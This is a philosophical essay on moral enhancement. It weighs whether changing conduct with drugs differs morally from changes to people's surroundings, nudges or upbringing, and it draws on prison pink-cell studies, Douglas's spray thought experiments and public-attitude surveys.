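One well-known attempt to improve conduct by changing people's surroundings began in 1979, when Alexander Schauss persuaded a naval correctional facility in Seattle to paint a holding cell bright pink. Schauss, who ran a small research institute in Tacoma, believed that looking at this particular shade made people weaker and calmer. He named it Baker-Miller pink after two men who worked at the facility. He reported that year that there had been no hostile behaviour during the first stage of confinement since the repainting, and that 15 minutes in the cell seemed to be enough. Other prisons soon copied the idea. Pugh accepts the report when he uses the pink cells to argue against Harris and Hauskeller.

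The evidence looked worse once other people tried the colour. According to Time's *A color that soothes inmates*, a jail commander in San Jose, California, found that prisoners were less hostile for the first 15 minutes in a pink cell but became more hostile after 20. After three hours, some were tearing the paint off the walls. The jail also found little overall difference in aggressive incidents between the year before it repainted a room and the year after. According to The Conversation's *Can pink really pacify?*, Schauss later tested a real pink cell, saw no effect, and worried that the colour might make prisoners more violent.

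Jarrett (2014), in *Are prisoners calmer when their cells are painted pink?*, describes flaws in the early research. In one study, an experimenter measured how hard prisoners could push against him while they looked at a pink or a blue card. He could see the card too, so he may have pushed back harder when it was pink. Another study compared prisoners in pink cells one year with prisoners in white cells another year.

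Genschow and colleagues ran a much better test in Switzerland with 59 men in special detention for breaking prison rules. They randomly assigned about half to entirely pink cells and the rest to white cells of the same size with grey floors. Trained guards rated each man's aggression on arrival and again after three days. The men calmed down equally in both groups, even though the guards could see the walls and any belief that pink is calming should have tilted their ratings in its favour. With 59 men, the test could have missed a small effect, and it could not have detected a calming effect that lasted only 15 minutes. Still, there is no good reason to believe that the paint works. Genschow and colleagues suspected that it might even backfire, because men could find a pink cell humiliating.

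Pugh can still ask about a colour that did calm prisoners. Many prison officials apparently would find using one acceptable, since they painted cells pink in the belief that it would work. But the example is weaker than it was, because people may have tolerated the paint only as decoration, or because they doubted that it did much. If a colour reliably calmed anyone who was angry and looked at it for 15 minutes, a government could paint the square outside parliament with it before a demonstration, and I doubt that many people would regard that as decoration.

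Quieter cells with more daylight might be a better example, because they could plausibly make prisoners less aggressive and nobody would call them an assault on freedom. But prisoners would want them anyway, so their consent is easy to assume, and the hard cases are changes that improve the conduct of people who would refuse them.

### Prison as a limit on wrongdoing

Pugh's other example, prison, doesn't depend on disputed psychology. Locking up a burglar takes away his freedom to burgle houses. Harris calls prison "the antithesis of freedom", and he can't easily reply that it leaves the burglar free to choose, because he thinks choices are worth little if they can't lead to action. So unless Harris objects to prisons, he seems to accept that the freedom to do wrong can be restricted for other people's safety.

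But most people would also say that the burglar deserves prison, or that the threat of it deters others. Someone who supports prison only because criminals deserve it need not believe that the state may restrict a person's freedom just to stop him doing wrong. She could therefore consistently reject a drug whose only purpose was prevention.

Pugh answers with the example of preventive detention, in which a state keeps holding people after they have served their sentences because it thinks they are likely to offend again. They have already had the punishment they deserved, so only prevention can justify keeping them. The example therefore separates prevention from punishment more clearly, but it makes the comparison less persuasive because preventive detention is controversial.

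Custody before trial is a better example. A court may lock up an unconvicted man because he is likely to attack a witness. He can't yet deserve punishment, but most people accept his detention if the danger is serious, the detention is short and a judge reviews it. So prevention alone can sometimes justify taking away the freedom to act wrongly. It is less clear that prevention can justify changing what someone wants. The detained man can still hate the witness and plan his revenge, and some people would say the state should leave him that freedom.

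### Do nudges give reasons?

Governments also try to improve conduct with nudges, which change the setting in which people choose without removing options or altering incentives much. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthiest food at eye level. Critics complain that nudges bypass reasoning, and supporters usually reply that something has to go at eye level anyway. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that both sides are wrong to accept that nudges bypass reasoning, because well-designed nudges give people reasons, even if they don't consciously notice those reasons. Customers treat eye-level placement as a recommendation from the cafeteria, and following a recommendation is often sensible.

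In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy had already defended "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to real evidence. Harris should like this type of nudge. For example, the chief judge might ask a colleague who shares James's politics to present the sentencing figures, because James is more likely to believe them from that colleague. A critic could object that the figures are equally good evidence whoever presents them. But the nudge looks much more like teaching than like pink paint, because James would end up with a true belief that he could check.

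In 2018, Douglas compared influences on the brain with influences through the environment. His 2022 paper, *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, discusses defences of nudging. It starts with the philosopher Andreas Schmidt's view that a way of deciding is rational if it reliably helps a person achieve her ends in the sort of environment she is in. By this standard, picking whatever is at eye level can be rational if the cafeteria has put good food there.

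Douglas then imagines a prison cafeteria so cool that the prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with a hormone that the body produces when short of water, and the prisoners feel thirstier and drink more. The staff have told them about the spray and they can see it, but they have nowhere else to eat. Thirst is a sensible guide to when to drink, and the spray makes it a better one. So on Schmidt's account, the spray neither exploits the prisoners' irrationality nor makes them less rational. Most people would still feel that it fails to treat them as rational agents.

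Perhaps this is because it gives them no reasons. A cook who says that spinach is full of vitamins gives a reason, and so does a prison that offers extra time in the games room to anyone who eats it. But it isn't obvious that a shelf does. Douglas doubts that people really recognise a recommendation in it. He compares them to someone who finds a receipt in the street and assumes that a stranger is recommending the shop. Even if a stranger had dropped it for that purpose, she would be right only by luck. In one experiment with a food display, only 3 of 91 people correctly identified the nudge afterwards, and telling customers why the food was there did not make the nudge more effective.

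Levy could retreat to the weaker claim that a nudge gives people a reason if it expresses the thought that they have a reason to act, and if their response depends on whether they really have one. But Douglas points out that the thirst spray could pass this test too. The staff use it because they think the prisoners have reason to drink, and it might work best on the most dehydrated. So Levy's defence of nudges would also cover some drugs that people have not agreed to take.

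I think this shows that the weaker claim is too weak. By that standard, a mother who slips a sleeping pill into her son's milk gives him a reason to go to bed, as long as the pill works better the more tired he is. A stricter standard would exclude the pill, but it would probably exclude many nudges too. The healthy shelf may be acceptable simply because little is at stake and anyone who wants chips can reach for them. If so, a critic who insists that moral change must come through reasons has to object to many harmless arrangements like it or admit that some influences are acceptable even though they don't give reasons.

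### Something in the water

In *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, Savić (2025) imagines a government adding a compound like oxytocin to the water supply, without people's consent, to make them less hostile to other social groups. Unlike the real hormone, the compound would be safe and predictable. Savić uses the case to argue against a definition of public health that would have to include such a measure. The case is also a good test of whether drugs differ from surroundings, if we compare the compound with an imaginary colour of street lighting that has exactly the same effect on a town.

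The council might defend the lamps by saying that it has to light the streets somehow but doesn't have to put anything in the water. Douglas (2022) examines this kind of argument in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*. Supporters of nudging often say that a nudge merely replaces one influence with another of the same kind. Douglas replies that chemistry always influences our choices too, for example through our blood sugar or the salt in our food. A cafeteria that sprayed a drug into the air to make people want vegetables would also be replacing one chemical influence with another. He expects most people to find the spray wrong anyway.

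The council usually has to choose a lamp but not a drug. But suppose the town has two wells, and one naturally contains a mineral that makes people a little friendlier. The council must choose a well, and once it knows about the mineral it can't avoid influencing people's feelings. Choosing the well with the mineral seems about as innocent as choosing the lamp that makes people friendlier. Adding the mineral to the other well seems worse, even if the water ends up the same.

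Douglas thinks the most promising explanation of the difference is a right to bodily integrity, which a deliberate chemical change may infringe but arranging a shelf does not. But he points out that philosophers usually base this right on a deeper right to control one's own life, which critics say nudges also infringe. Supporters answer that a nudge is acceptable if people know that such measures are in use, can easily avoid them, and are not exploited through their irrationality. The vegetable spray could meet all of these conditions, so supporters of nudging still have to explain why influencing the body is worse. I suspect that many people care more about what enters their bodies, since even fluoride in tap water, which only affects teeth, still causes arguments.

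Openness doesn't favour either method. The council could announce the compound on every water bill and not tell residents that the lamps they see are making them friendlier. In the food experiment that Douglas cites, the display worked just as well when customers knew its purpose, despite the common criticism, mentioned in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (2024), that nudges "work best in the dark". The compound would presumably also work on people who knew about it, so the council would have no good excuse for secrecy in either case.

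The lamps are easier to avoid than the treated water. Most people can draw the curtains, but everyone has to drink, and bottled water is expensive and heavy. A woman at home can also notice how she feels away from the lamps and decide whether she likes their effect. If she drinks the compound every day, she may never be able to make that comparison. The council could solve this by supplying untreated water as well, or by offering the compound only at pharmacies. Then people could choose it as James chooses his drug, although the most hostile residents would probably be the least likely to ask for it.

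Whichever method the council uses, somebody has to decide how friendly people should be, and towards whom. *After the Pandemic* accepts that there is something objectionable about a small group deciding the norms of a much larger one, but treats this as a reason to reject particular schemes rather than all of them. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, worries that even when nudged people reason well, designers can steer them towards the designers' own ends. A council that began by reducing hostility to minorities might later use the same methods to reduce hostility to itself. Sparrow expects that authoritarian governments would find it much easier to use drugs to make people docile than to make them moral, and effective lamps would be just as useful to such a government.

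A public vote would help, though Sparrow points out that it would still impose the majority's view on everyone else. Most laws do this too. The vote should at least come before the programme starts, because making people less hostile may also make them less willing to object. The lamps have an advantage here too, since the council could hold the next vote in daylight, when the lamps are off.

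## Do people judge a pill and a lesson differently, and does that settle anything?

The overgeneralisation argument depends on readers agreeing that a man may stay away from a bar and that parents may correct a toddler. Philosophers mostly consult their own reactions to such cases and assume that other people share them. A few researchers have asked the public about moral enhancement pills, which most people disliked, but not about cases like the man avoiding the bar.

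Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 384 Americans to read about a 13-year-old who was bullying another pupil. The bully could join a four-week programme to increase empathy, which involved a daily oxytocin-based pill in one version and a daily video game in the other. The text described both as equally safe and effective. Each participant read one version and rated it from 0 to 100 on a series of questions. The researchers excluded 91 people who could not remember whose child was the bully, which left 293.

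| Question | Points by which the pill scored lower | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bully take part? | 42 | 1.38 |
| Should the bully have to take part? | 45 | 1.39 |
| Should children at high risk of becoming bullies have to take part? | 27 | 0.84 |
| Should all children have to take part? | 43 | 1.33 |
| Would society be better off if everyone had to take part? | 31 | 0.82 |
| Would you take part yourself? | 39 | 1.13 |

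The effect size is the gap measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants' age, sex and experience of bullying made no difference.

Half the participants imagined that their child was the bully, and half that their child was the victim. This had little effect on most answers, but support for making the bully take the pill was about 13 points lower when the bully was the participant's own child. There was no such drop among participants who read about the game.

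Budić, Galjak and Rakić (2021), in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, put similar scenarios to 337 people in Serbia. These participants rated both drug and non-drug methods and could see that only the method had changed, yet they still strongly preferred the non-drug methods. The participants were volunteers who found the questionnaire online, and were mostly women, mostly urban and unusually well educated. People with advanced degrees were the least keen on the drugs, so a representative sample might have been slightly more favourable to them.

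Budić and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tended to go together. They named one group "fear of change", although its most typical statement was that moral bioenhancement is unethical because its means are unethical. Someone who agrees with that statement may be afraid, but is also expressing a moral view. People who agreed that the end justifies the means were somewhat more supportive of the drugs, which suggests that some of the disagreement about pills comes from a wider disagreement about ethics.

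More recent work points the same way, though it concerns soldiers and not moral improvement. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* reports that people found an enhancement much less ethical if it involved drugs, and more ethical if it was reversible.

### Kindness is the last thing people want to enhance

People are especially reluctant to take drugs that would change their own moral traits. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve aspects of their personality and abilities. Carter (2015) reports in *Putting a Price on Empathy* that, of 19 traits, participants were least willing to enhance kindness (9 per cent were willing) and empathy (13 per cent). They also considered these two traits the most fundamental to who they were.

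This reluctance need not be moral disapproval. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Someone might refuse a kindness drug because she thinks she is kind enough already. James, by contrast, thinks he is not fair enough. Riis and colleagues also found that people became more interested in a drug when an advertisement said it would enable their true self rather than enhance it. Carter points out that they tested this on feeling comfortable with strangers, which people consider less fundamental than kindness, so the finding may not hold for moral traits.

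These findings are a problem for Persson and Savulescu, because a voluntary programme would probably attract few people. The philosopher Vojin Rakić has suggested rewarding people who enhance themselves, for instance with lower taxes. Carter expects this to cause outrage, since it would put a price on something many people consider priceless. As Specker and colleagues point out, only a totalitarian state could introduce moral bioenhancement widely without public support.

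### Why the pill did so badly

Specker and colleagues also asked participants to explain their ratings, and counted 202 objections to the programme. A third were that drugs should not be used at all, for example because they are artificial or because the child was not ill. Another 18 per cent were that the programme was superficial, and 15 per cent that people should try something else first. Only 8 per cent concerned safety.

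People don't always know what caused their judgements, however, so safety may have mattered more than this suggests. Participants who supported the programme mentioned its safety more often when it was a game than when it was a pill, although they had read that the two were equally safe. Concern about side effects would also explain why people were more reluctant to make their own child take the pill. A parent can reasonably doubt a stranger who says a new drug is harmless. Doubts about whether the pill would work were also reasonable, since oxytocin's best-known effect on trust later failed to replicate.

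The video game also differs from the pill in more than one way. A child who plays it has to do something, and may practise seeing things from another person's point of view. Many participants seem to have wanted this. Of 153 comments about how to respond to bullying, 48 said the bully needed teaching and 35 mentioned understanding. Only two mentioned moral agency, although philosophers have written a lot about it. Specker and colleagues suggest that the public wants the child to learn something as well as stop bullying.

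If so, people may object to any method that teaches nothing, whether or not it involves a drug. Researchers could test this by comparing the pill with a classroom scent that had the same effect, and an ordinary lesson with one that a child attends after taking a drug that helps her learn. The Serbian survey offers a hint. Participants read that the pill improved the bully's ability to understand what others were feeling, which sounds partly like the kind of cognitive improvement Harris would welcome, but they still preferred other methods. They may not have believed the description.

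The title of the American study claims evidence that means matter morally, but the study shows only that they matter to people, and the majority could be mistaken. The study also doesn't count against the judgement that the philanderer may stay at home, because none of its questions were about him. But it makes it harder to argue directly from his case to James's, since many people do not seem to share Douglas's intuition that the two are morally alike.

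### Coffee and the sultan

A defender of the drug can reply that people approve of whatever they are used to. In the 17th century, the Ottoman sultan Murad IV banned drinking coffee in public in his capital because he thought such a stimulating drink might threaten public order. More than 30 per cent of the world's population now drinks coffee every day, and hardly anyone thinks it is wrong. Martín, Rueda and colleagues tell this story in *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction* and ask whether coffee became acceptable partly because it became common.

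They tested the idea on 501 Spanish speakers. In one story, Mary, a 44-year-old researcher, takes a new drug to improve her concentration because she wants a promotion. Participants read that the drug was completely safe and how many working people and students used it, with figures that ranged from about 10 to 90 per cent. Participants approved more of enhancements like Mary's when they were common. When a patient used the same drug to treat an illness, its popularity made no difference.

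The effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.16 between popularity and approval, so popularity accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in approval. In an earlier experiment, telling people that an enhancement was easy to obtain did not make them approve of it more. None of the stories involved moral traits. So the study does not come close to explaining the 42-point gap, though reading one sentence about a drug's popularity is a poor substitute for growing up in a world full of lessons and without empathy pills.

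Labels may matter as well. The philosopher Walter Veit mentions research in which people's attitudes to a cognitive enhancer depended on whether the researchers called it a herb or a pharmaceutical.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. They were writing about intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If she says no, she seems to believe the present level is about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so she should explain why she believes it.

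She may have a good explanation. Change may bring its own burdens or risks, or the present level may have evolved for good reasons. A passage quoted on LessWrong's page about the *reversal test* states that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

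The reversal test is easy to apply to the strength of James's aversion. Nobody thinks a stronger aversion would be good, and there is no reason to think its present strength is ideal. But Harris can agree with both points, because he objects to the method and not the goal. The test in its original form therefore does not apply to his objection.

Reversing which method is familiar might show whether we distrust the tablet mostly because it is new. Suppose a country's judges have taken a mild tablet against prejudice for 300 years, and nobody there has ever tried to change an adult's feelings by teaching. A reformer now proposes a course in which judges spend weeks listening to moving stories about defendants' childhoods. People might worry that a gifted storyteller could manipulate the judges, and that the effects couldn't be undone by stopping a tablet. If their suspicion of the course seems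 to come mostly from its novelty, our suspicion of the tablet may too. But they would also have 300 years of experience with the tablet, which we lack.

### What a long record can and cannot tell us

The objector's best reply is that a preference for the familiar is reasonable if familiar things have had time to reveal their faults. This might explain the results of Martín and colleagues, since it is easier to believe a claim that a drug is safe if most of your colleagues already take it. The results for patients are harder to explain this way, because safety matters to them too. But people may tolerate more risk in treating an illness, and their approval of treatment was already high.

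Other evidence suggests that safety is not the whole explanation. Martín and colleagues cite experiments with economic games in which people judged both selfish and generous behaviour more favourably when it was common. Selfishness is no safer for its victims when it is common. Perhaps people blame someone less for doing what everybody does, which may be fair to that person but doesn't make the behaviour right.

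How much a long record tells us also depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. A man who drinks too much coffee sleeps badly the same night and can work out why. Europeans smoked tobacco for more than three centuries before researchers established that it causes lung cancer, because the disease takes decades to develop and many smokers never get it. The effects of an upbringing are more like those of tobacco. Many generations thought that hitting children was good for them. The effects appear slowly, parents cannot compare their daughter with the woman she would otherwise have become, and if they have taught her to approve of something cruel, she won't report it as a fault.

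If people distrust James's drug because nobody knows its long-term effects, their distrust is a good reason to test it carefully. But it doesn't support the claim that changing an emotion directly is wrong in itself, and it should fade if the tests go well.

Some preferences for the status quo have nothing to do with risk. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist, even if something else would be slightly better. A father might value teaching his son to be kind as part of their life together, and not want to replace the lessons with a tablet that worked just as well. That is a good reason to keep the lessons, but not to keep James's aversion, which has no value to preserve.

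### Whose approval is more reliable?

If approval follows custom, that is a problem for Douglas too, because he relies on our approval of avoiding temptation and disciplining small children. Both practices are very customary, so someone who dismisses the dislike of pills as mere habit can't assume that our approval of these practices is sound.

One way to test whether familiarity explains these judgments is to vary how familiar a practice is without changing how it works. Some gamblers install software that blocks betting sites on their own phones. This is a new form of avoidance, but people tend to think it is a good idea when they first hear of it, so approval of avoidance doesn't seem to depend much on familiarity. Dislike of drugs that improve conduct seems to depend on it more. A father who is irritable in the morning may drink coffee before his children wake up so that he doesn't snap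 at them. He is using a drug to improve his conduct, partly by changing his mood, and nobody minds, though people may also be more relaxed about coffee because its effects are mild and soon wear off.

Another reason to approve of early discipline is that parents can't avoid influencing a toddler's feelings, since ignoring her when she bites also teaches her something. They have to choose between methods, and it is hard to imagine a decent childhood without any praise or correction. This supports having some discipline, but not necessarily the traditional kind. James, by contrast, can decline his drug, although the defendants in his court will then still be subject to his aversion.

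So our approval of the philanderer's plan, and of gentle discipline for small children, deserves more trust than our unease about James's drug. This difference in trust is smaller for long-established practices whose effects are slow and hard to see, such as teaching children to be ashamed. Our unease is still worth taking seriously as a warning about unknown risks. But if a few hundred judges took the drug for ten years, sentenced more fairly and showed no loss of other feelings, anyone who still objected would need a reason other than that the drug is new.

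## Can the objections be narrowed without becoming ad hoc?

An objector who no longer claims that directly altering emotions is always wrong has to say when it is wrong. If she just exempts the practices she would be embarrassed to condemn, nobody has reason to trust the rest of her objection.

Suppose a landlord forbids animals in his flats because they disturb the neighbours, and a tenant points out that her goldfish disturbs nobody. If he changes the rule to "no animals except goldfish", the restriction is ad hoc, because its only support is that it removes a counterexample. He would do better to forbid noisy animals. Noise was his reason for having a rule, and the new version also settles whether tortoises and parrots are allowed, while still keeping out barking dogs.

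A principled restriction on an objection to moral enhancement should pass the same three tests. It should have a reason independent of the counterexample, sort new cases sensibly, and still cover what the objector set out to oppose. It doesn't matter if a counterexample prompted the restriction, since people often discover the limits of their rules that way.

What a narrowed objection still has to cover depends on who is making it. Harris set out to oppose drugs like James's, whereas Sparrow worries mainly about state-run programmes. An objector may honestly decide that her original target was too broad, but she has then conceded part of the argument.

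### A spray and a coat of paint

In his 2018 chapter *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas looks for a reason to think that changing people's motives with a drug is worse than changing them through their surroundings. He imagines three prison superintendents. The first, worried about attacks among prisoners, releases a visible, scentless spray into the corridors that acts on the brain to reduce extreme aggressive impulses. The second has the same problem and paints the corridors a soothing green, which has the same effect on anyone who sees it. The third has an outbreak of a respiratory virus and uses a spray that makes infected prisoners less likely to pass it on but does not help their own illness.

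Douglas calls these cases Calming Spray, Calming Walls and Antiviral Spray, and makes them as alike as he can. Each superintendent announces what she is doing and obeys the law, and none of the methods has a known health risk. The effects last equally long and prevent about equally serious harm, and none of the prisoners has consented.

Douglas expects most readers to think Calming Spray is the worst of the three. Both sprays enter the prisoners' bodies to a similar degree, so some of what is wrong with Calming Spray must lie in what it does to their minds. But Calming Walls does the same thing to their minds, and it seems innocuous to him. He doesn't defend that judgement, and addresses his argument only to people who share it. They need to explain why the spray's way of changing minds is worse.

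One explanation is that a superintendent has authority over the colour of a corridor but not over the chemistry of a prisoner's brain. Bublitz and Merkel make a similar distinction. They observe that people may paint their houses and design their shops as they like, even though this deliberately changes the minds of visitors, whereas secretly spraying someone with oxytocin does not normally express any interest that the law protects.

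Douglas asks why brains are off limits. If the reason is that they are parts of bodies, that doesn't explain why Calming Spray is worse than Antiviral Spray. If the reason is mental interference, the problem must be how the spray works, because the superintendent may affect prisoners' minds in other ways. She may tell a man that he is going home tomorrow if that is true, and she may use a class to make prisoners less aggressive. But if the problem is how the spray works, using it would presumably be wrong whoever did it, so the superintendent's authority would not help explain why it is wrong.

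This argument may be too quick. Bublitz and Merkel could say that deliberately changing someone's mind always needs a justification, and that the right to decorate provides it. Authority would then explain why the paint is excusable rather than why the spray is wrong. But this reply works better for a householder than for a superintendent who chose green only for its effect on the prisoners, not to express her own taste.

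Another explanation is that the spray does not engage the prisoners' reason. Douglas finds versions of this view in Harris, Sparrow and Elizabeth Shaw, who writes that such interventions can amount to treating someone as "a puppet, an automaton or a robot". But Douglas points out that the spray may leave prisoners better able to reason, because a man with weaker aggressive impulses can think before he acts. So the objection has to be that the spray changes a man's motives first, and any better thinking comes afterwards. If he instead read literature that aroused his sympathy for victims of violence, his motives would change because he had understood what he read.

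But painting prison walls green also bypasses reason. In Douglas's example, a prisoner sees the green walls and grows calmer through a brute subconscious mechanism, without being given a reason to. If the spray is wrong because it bypasses reason, then painting the walls is wrong too.

On some views in aesthetics, a colour can really be calming, so that feeling calm is a fitting response to it, much as laughter is to a good joke. This step of Douglas's argument depends on his stipulation that either these views are false or his prisoners are not responding in this way, which readers may find hard to imagine. When they call a soothing green innocuous, they may be thinking of pleasant rooms, which do give people some reason to relax. A colour that calmed men who found it hideous would be a better match for the spray, but painting a prison that colour would be less obviously innocuous.

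### Does it matter that people can see the paint?

Douglas thinks the most promising difference is that the paint works through perception, while the spray would work even on a blindfolded man. He says this could explain the moral difference only if there were an independent reason to think perception matters, for instance that it also made sense of other judgements. This requirement is close to the first two tests above. He considers two possible reasons.

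The prisoners can see the spray in the air just as they can see the green paint, so if perception makes an influence easier to monitor, it does so in both cases. How green calms them is as hidden from them as the chemistry of the spray.

It might also make an influence easier to resist. A prisoner could avoid the paint by keeping his eyes shut and the spray by wearing a gas mask, and Douglas stipulates that these are about equally burdensome. If the prisoner looks at a green wall, he can't simply decide not to see green or not to be calmed by it. He could work himself into a rage to counteract the effect, but Douglas stipulates that this would work equally well against the spray. Since Calming Spray still seems worse, resistibility can't explain the difference.

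Douglas thinks this leaves three options, all awkward. The spray's effect on the mind may not be seriously objectionable, in which case Calming Spray is not much worse than Antiviral Spray. The paint may be seriously objectionable, in which case so are many nudges. Or there may be a moral difference that nobody can satisfactorily explain. He does not know which option is the least bad.

The argument relies heavily on readers' reactions after they have accepted the stipulations. In ordinary life, people can usually look away from a wall but can't stop breathing. Someone who has learned to be warier of what she breathes than of what she sees will probably stay that way even when told that, in this prison, both are equally hard to avoid. Her reaction may be a sensible habit that doesn't fit this case, and there may be no further moral difference.

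If so, the perceptual route is a rule of thumb, like "don't accept tablets from strangers". People can usually notice, avoid and complain about an influence more easily when they perceive it. This is an independent reason for the rule, so the rule is not ad hoc. But the rule has no force where that reason is missing, as when James reads the label on his own tablets.

Douglas also considers interference with the body and with the mind separately, but the two may be worse in combination. Reading a diary someone left on a park bench is bad, and so is walking into her house uninvited, but walking into her house to read her diary seems worse than the two added together. People rely on their front doors to keep their diaries private, and perhaps they rely on their bodies to keep others from tampering with their feelings. Calming Spray reaches the mind by entering the body, which neither of the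 other methods does, so this explanation fits how most readers would rank the three. It offers a way out of Douglas's trilemma, but it gives no reason to object to James's case, because he is altering his own feelings.

Douglas has since argued that some influences that do not act directly on the brain are also wrong. His book *Protecting Minds* (2026) defends a right against mental interference, which protects people from some changes to their minds made through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the change must also be significant. Giving someone drugs or brain stimulation without consent violates this right most clearly, but Douglas thinks subliminal images and some forms of conditioning can violate it too. His example of conditioning is the loot box, a bundle of random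 prizes in a video game.

This fits his earlier defence of the man who shows himself subliminal images of poverty, since that man chose to see them. But it raises a question about toddlers, because parents who praise them for sharing are also conditioning people who have not agreed to it.

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a broader right to form one's attitudes in the light of reasons. Influences on someone's thinking are fully permissible only if they try to engage her rational faculties, which excludes nudges and advertisements that give no reasons. This view is hard to call ad hoc, since it follows directly from the value of reasoning. But it seems to count against dimming the lights at a dinner party to help shy guests relax. To sort such cases sensibly, it would need a further limit, such as applying only to influences that are strong or hard to escape.

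### Interfering with the body

An objector could instead object only to methods that interfere with a person's body, as drugs do and most traditional methods do not. This restriction easily passes the first test, because people accept the right to control one's own body for reasons unrelated to moral enhancement. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) cite legal sources that use this right to explain why doctors need a patient's consent. Touching someone without consent can lead to a claim for damages and, at least in theory, a charge of assault.

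In *Self-Ownership and Disgust*, Freiman and Lerner question the source of the intuitive support for such rights. Philosophers often defend self-ownership by asking whether the state could redistribute kidneys or eyeballs. Freiman and Lerner suspect that people say no out of revulsion rather than principle. They gave people cases that violated self-ownership to the same extent, only some of which involved invading the body. In the invasive cases, 68 per cent thought the violation was wrong, compared with 37 per cent in the others.

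There are other good reasons to keep strangers away from one's body, such as pain, infection and fear, so this doesn't discredit the right. But it suggests caution when someone feels sure that a tablet is far worse than a coat of paint and can't say why.

The restriction also misses much of what people object to. If an official slipped the drug into James's coffee, James would object far more to someone altering his feelings than to swallowing a few milligrams of powder. He would be just as angry if the official produced the same change by hiding flashing images in the court's computer screens, even though no drug would enter his body.

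Bodily integrity also doesn't explain why parents should be slower to drug a toddler than to praise him. Parents routinely interfere with small children's bodies. They carry a toddler away from a child he has bitten, brush his teeth while he struggles and take him to be vaccinated. A drug may need a stronger justification than any of these, but that is because of its risks and its effects on his mind.

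### Taking an active part

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, propose a different restriction. They think the distinction between direct and indirect methods matters only because it often coincides with one between passive and active methods. A passive method changes a person without her psychological involvement or effort, whereas an active one works only if she does something. *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* gives the example of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient has to work over time at changing how she thinks and acts. Some methods lie in between, such as neurofeedback, in which someone learns to control her brain activity by watching a display of it.

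Focquaert and Schermer have good reasons for preferring active methods. A patient who dislikes how therapy is changing her can stop making the effort, but a passive method might change her so much that she no longer wants to withdraw, even though she would have wanted to before. It might also change who she is abruptly, or without her noticing. They would still allow passive methods with safeguards, such as warning people about upsetting changes and offering them counselling afterwards. The counselling could help people decide whether they endorse who they have become.

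This restriction seems to help Harris distinguish James, whose method is mostly passive because he only has to swallow a drug, from the philanderer, who has to make an effort every evening he stays at home. But the reasons behind the restriction don't apply to James. His drug wears off overnight, so each morning his judgement is as it was before, and he can decide whether to take the drug again. It also changes only one reaction and leaves most of his character alone. A rule can reasonably cover a few cases its reasons don't apply to if making exceptions would be difficult, but that isn't a reason to think James is doing something wrong.

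The idea of participation is also ambiguous. Gaus, in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, calls it "either rare or worthless", and there is a good case for this. If taking part means working deliberately on one's own character, very little moral learning involves it, because most people become kinder or fairer while doing other things. If it means doing anything that helps to bring about the change, James takes part just by opening the packet.

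Focquaert and Schermer, replying to Bublitz, agreed to consider treating active participation as one aspect of control. That seems an improvement, because participation gets its value from control. For example, a woman forced to do exercises in a re-education camp participates a great deal without having any control.

Huang (2026), in *I Feel I Need to Think about It*, narrows the objection according to what is changed rather than how. She grants that real moral improvement may have to engage reason, but argues that some feelings give people moral knowledge they might not get otherwise. Pity for a frightened witness, for example, can alert a judge to something he has overlooked. Huang therefore thinks the usual worries apply only to interventions that directly change moods, such as gloom or cheerfulness, which are not about anything in particular. She has an independent reason for this restriction,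 but the narrowed objection would still apply to a judge who improves his mood fairly directly by going to bed early before a trial, which nobody objects to. It also doesn't cover James, because his aversion is an emotion about particular people, and the information it gives him about them is false.

### The trouble with consent

Most people would probably first suggest limiting the objections to treatment without consent, and this restriction clearly has independent support. An operation that is a treatment when the patient agrees can be an assault when she refuses. The restriction also distinguishes James choosing to take his drug from a court forcing it on him, which many of the other restrictions treat alike. Critics such as Reichlin, who think their objections are strongest against treatment without consent, can accept it without giving up much. Harris can't, since it permits what he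 set out to oppose.

Small children can't consent to anything, so the restriction has to account for them. In medicine, parents may consent on a child's behalf if the treatment is in her interests, but they could consent to a morally enhancing drug in the same way. Moral improvement also fits this model awkwardly because, as Focquaert and Schermer note, its benefits may go to society and not to the person who undergoes it. When a boy stops hitting, the other children at nursery are the first to gain. He gains too, since they may start to play with him, but his parents would be right to stop him even if he didn't.

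More generally, people influence each other without consent all the time, and much of this is fine. A friend who thinks James has been unfair may tell him so without asking permission, even if he would rather not hear it. So consent alone can't show which influences are wrong. It makes some influences acceptable that would otherwise be wrong, but the objector still has to say what would make them wrong without consent. Douglas's right against mental interference and the appeal to bodily integrity are two attempts to do that.

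### Choosing what a child will be like

Another restriction starts from the relationship between parents and children. Gheaus (2016), in *Parental Genetic Shaping and Parental Environmental Shaping*, opposes Nicholas Agar's principle that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's environment, they may also do so by changing the child's genes. She admits that the usual complaints about designing children do not refute him. Parents who want their daughter to beat other children in competitions, or to live out the parents' idea of a good life, can pursue these aims with genes or with lessons, so any objection to the aims applies to both methods.

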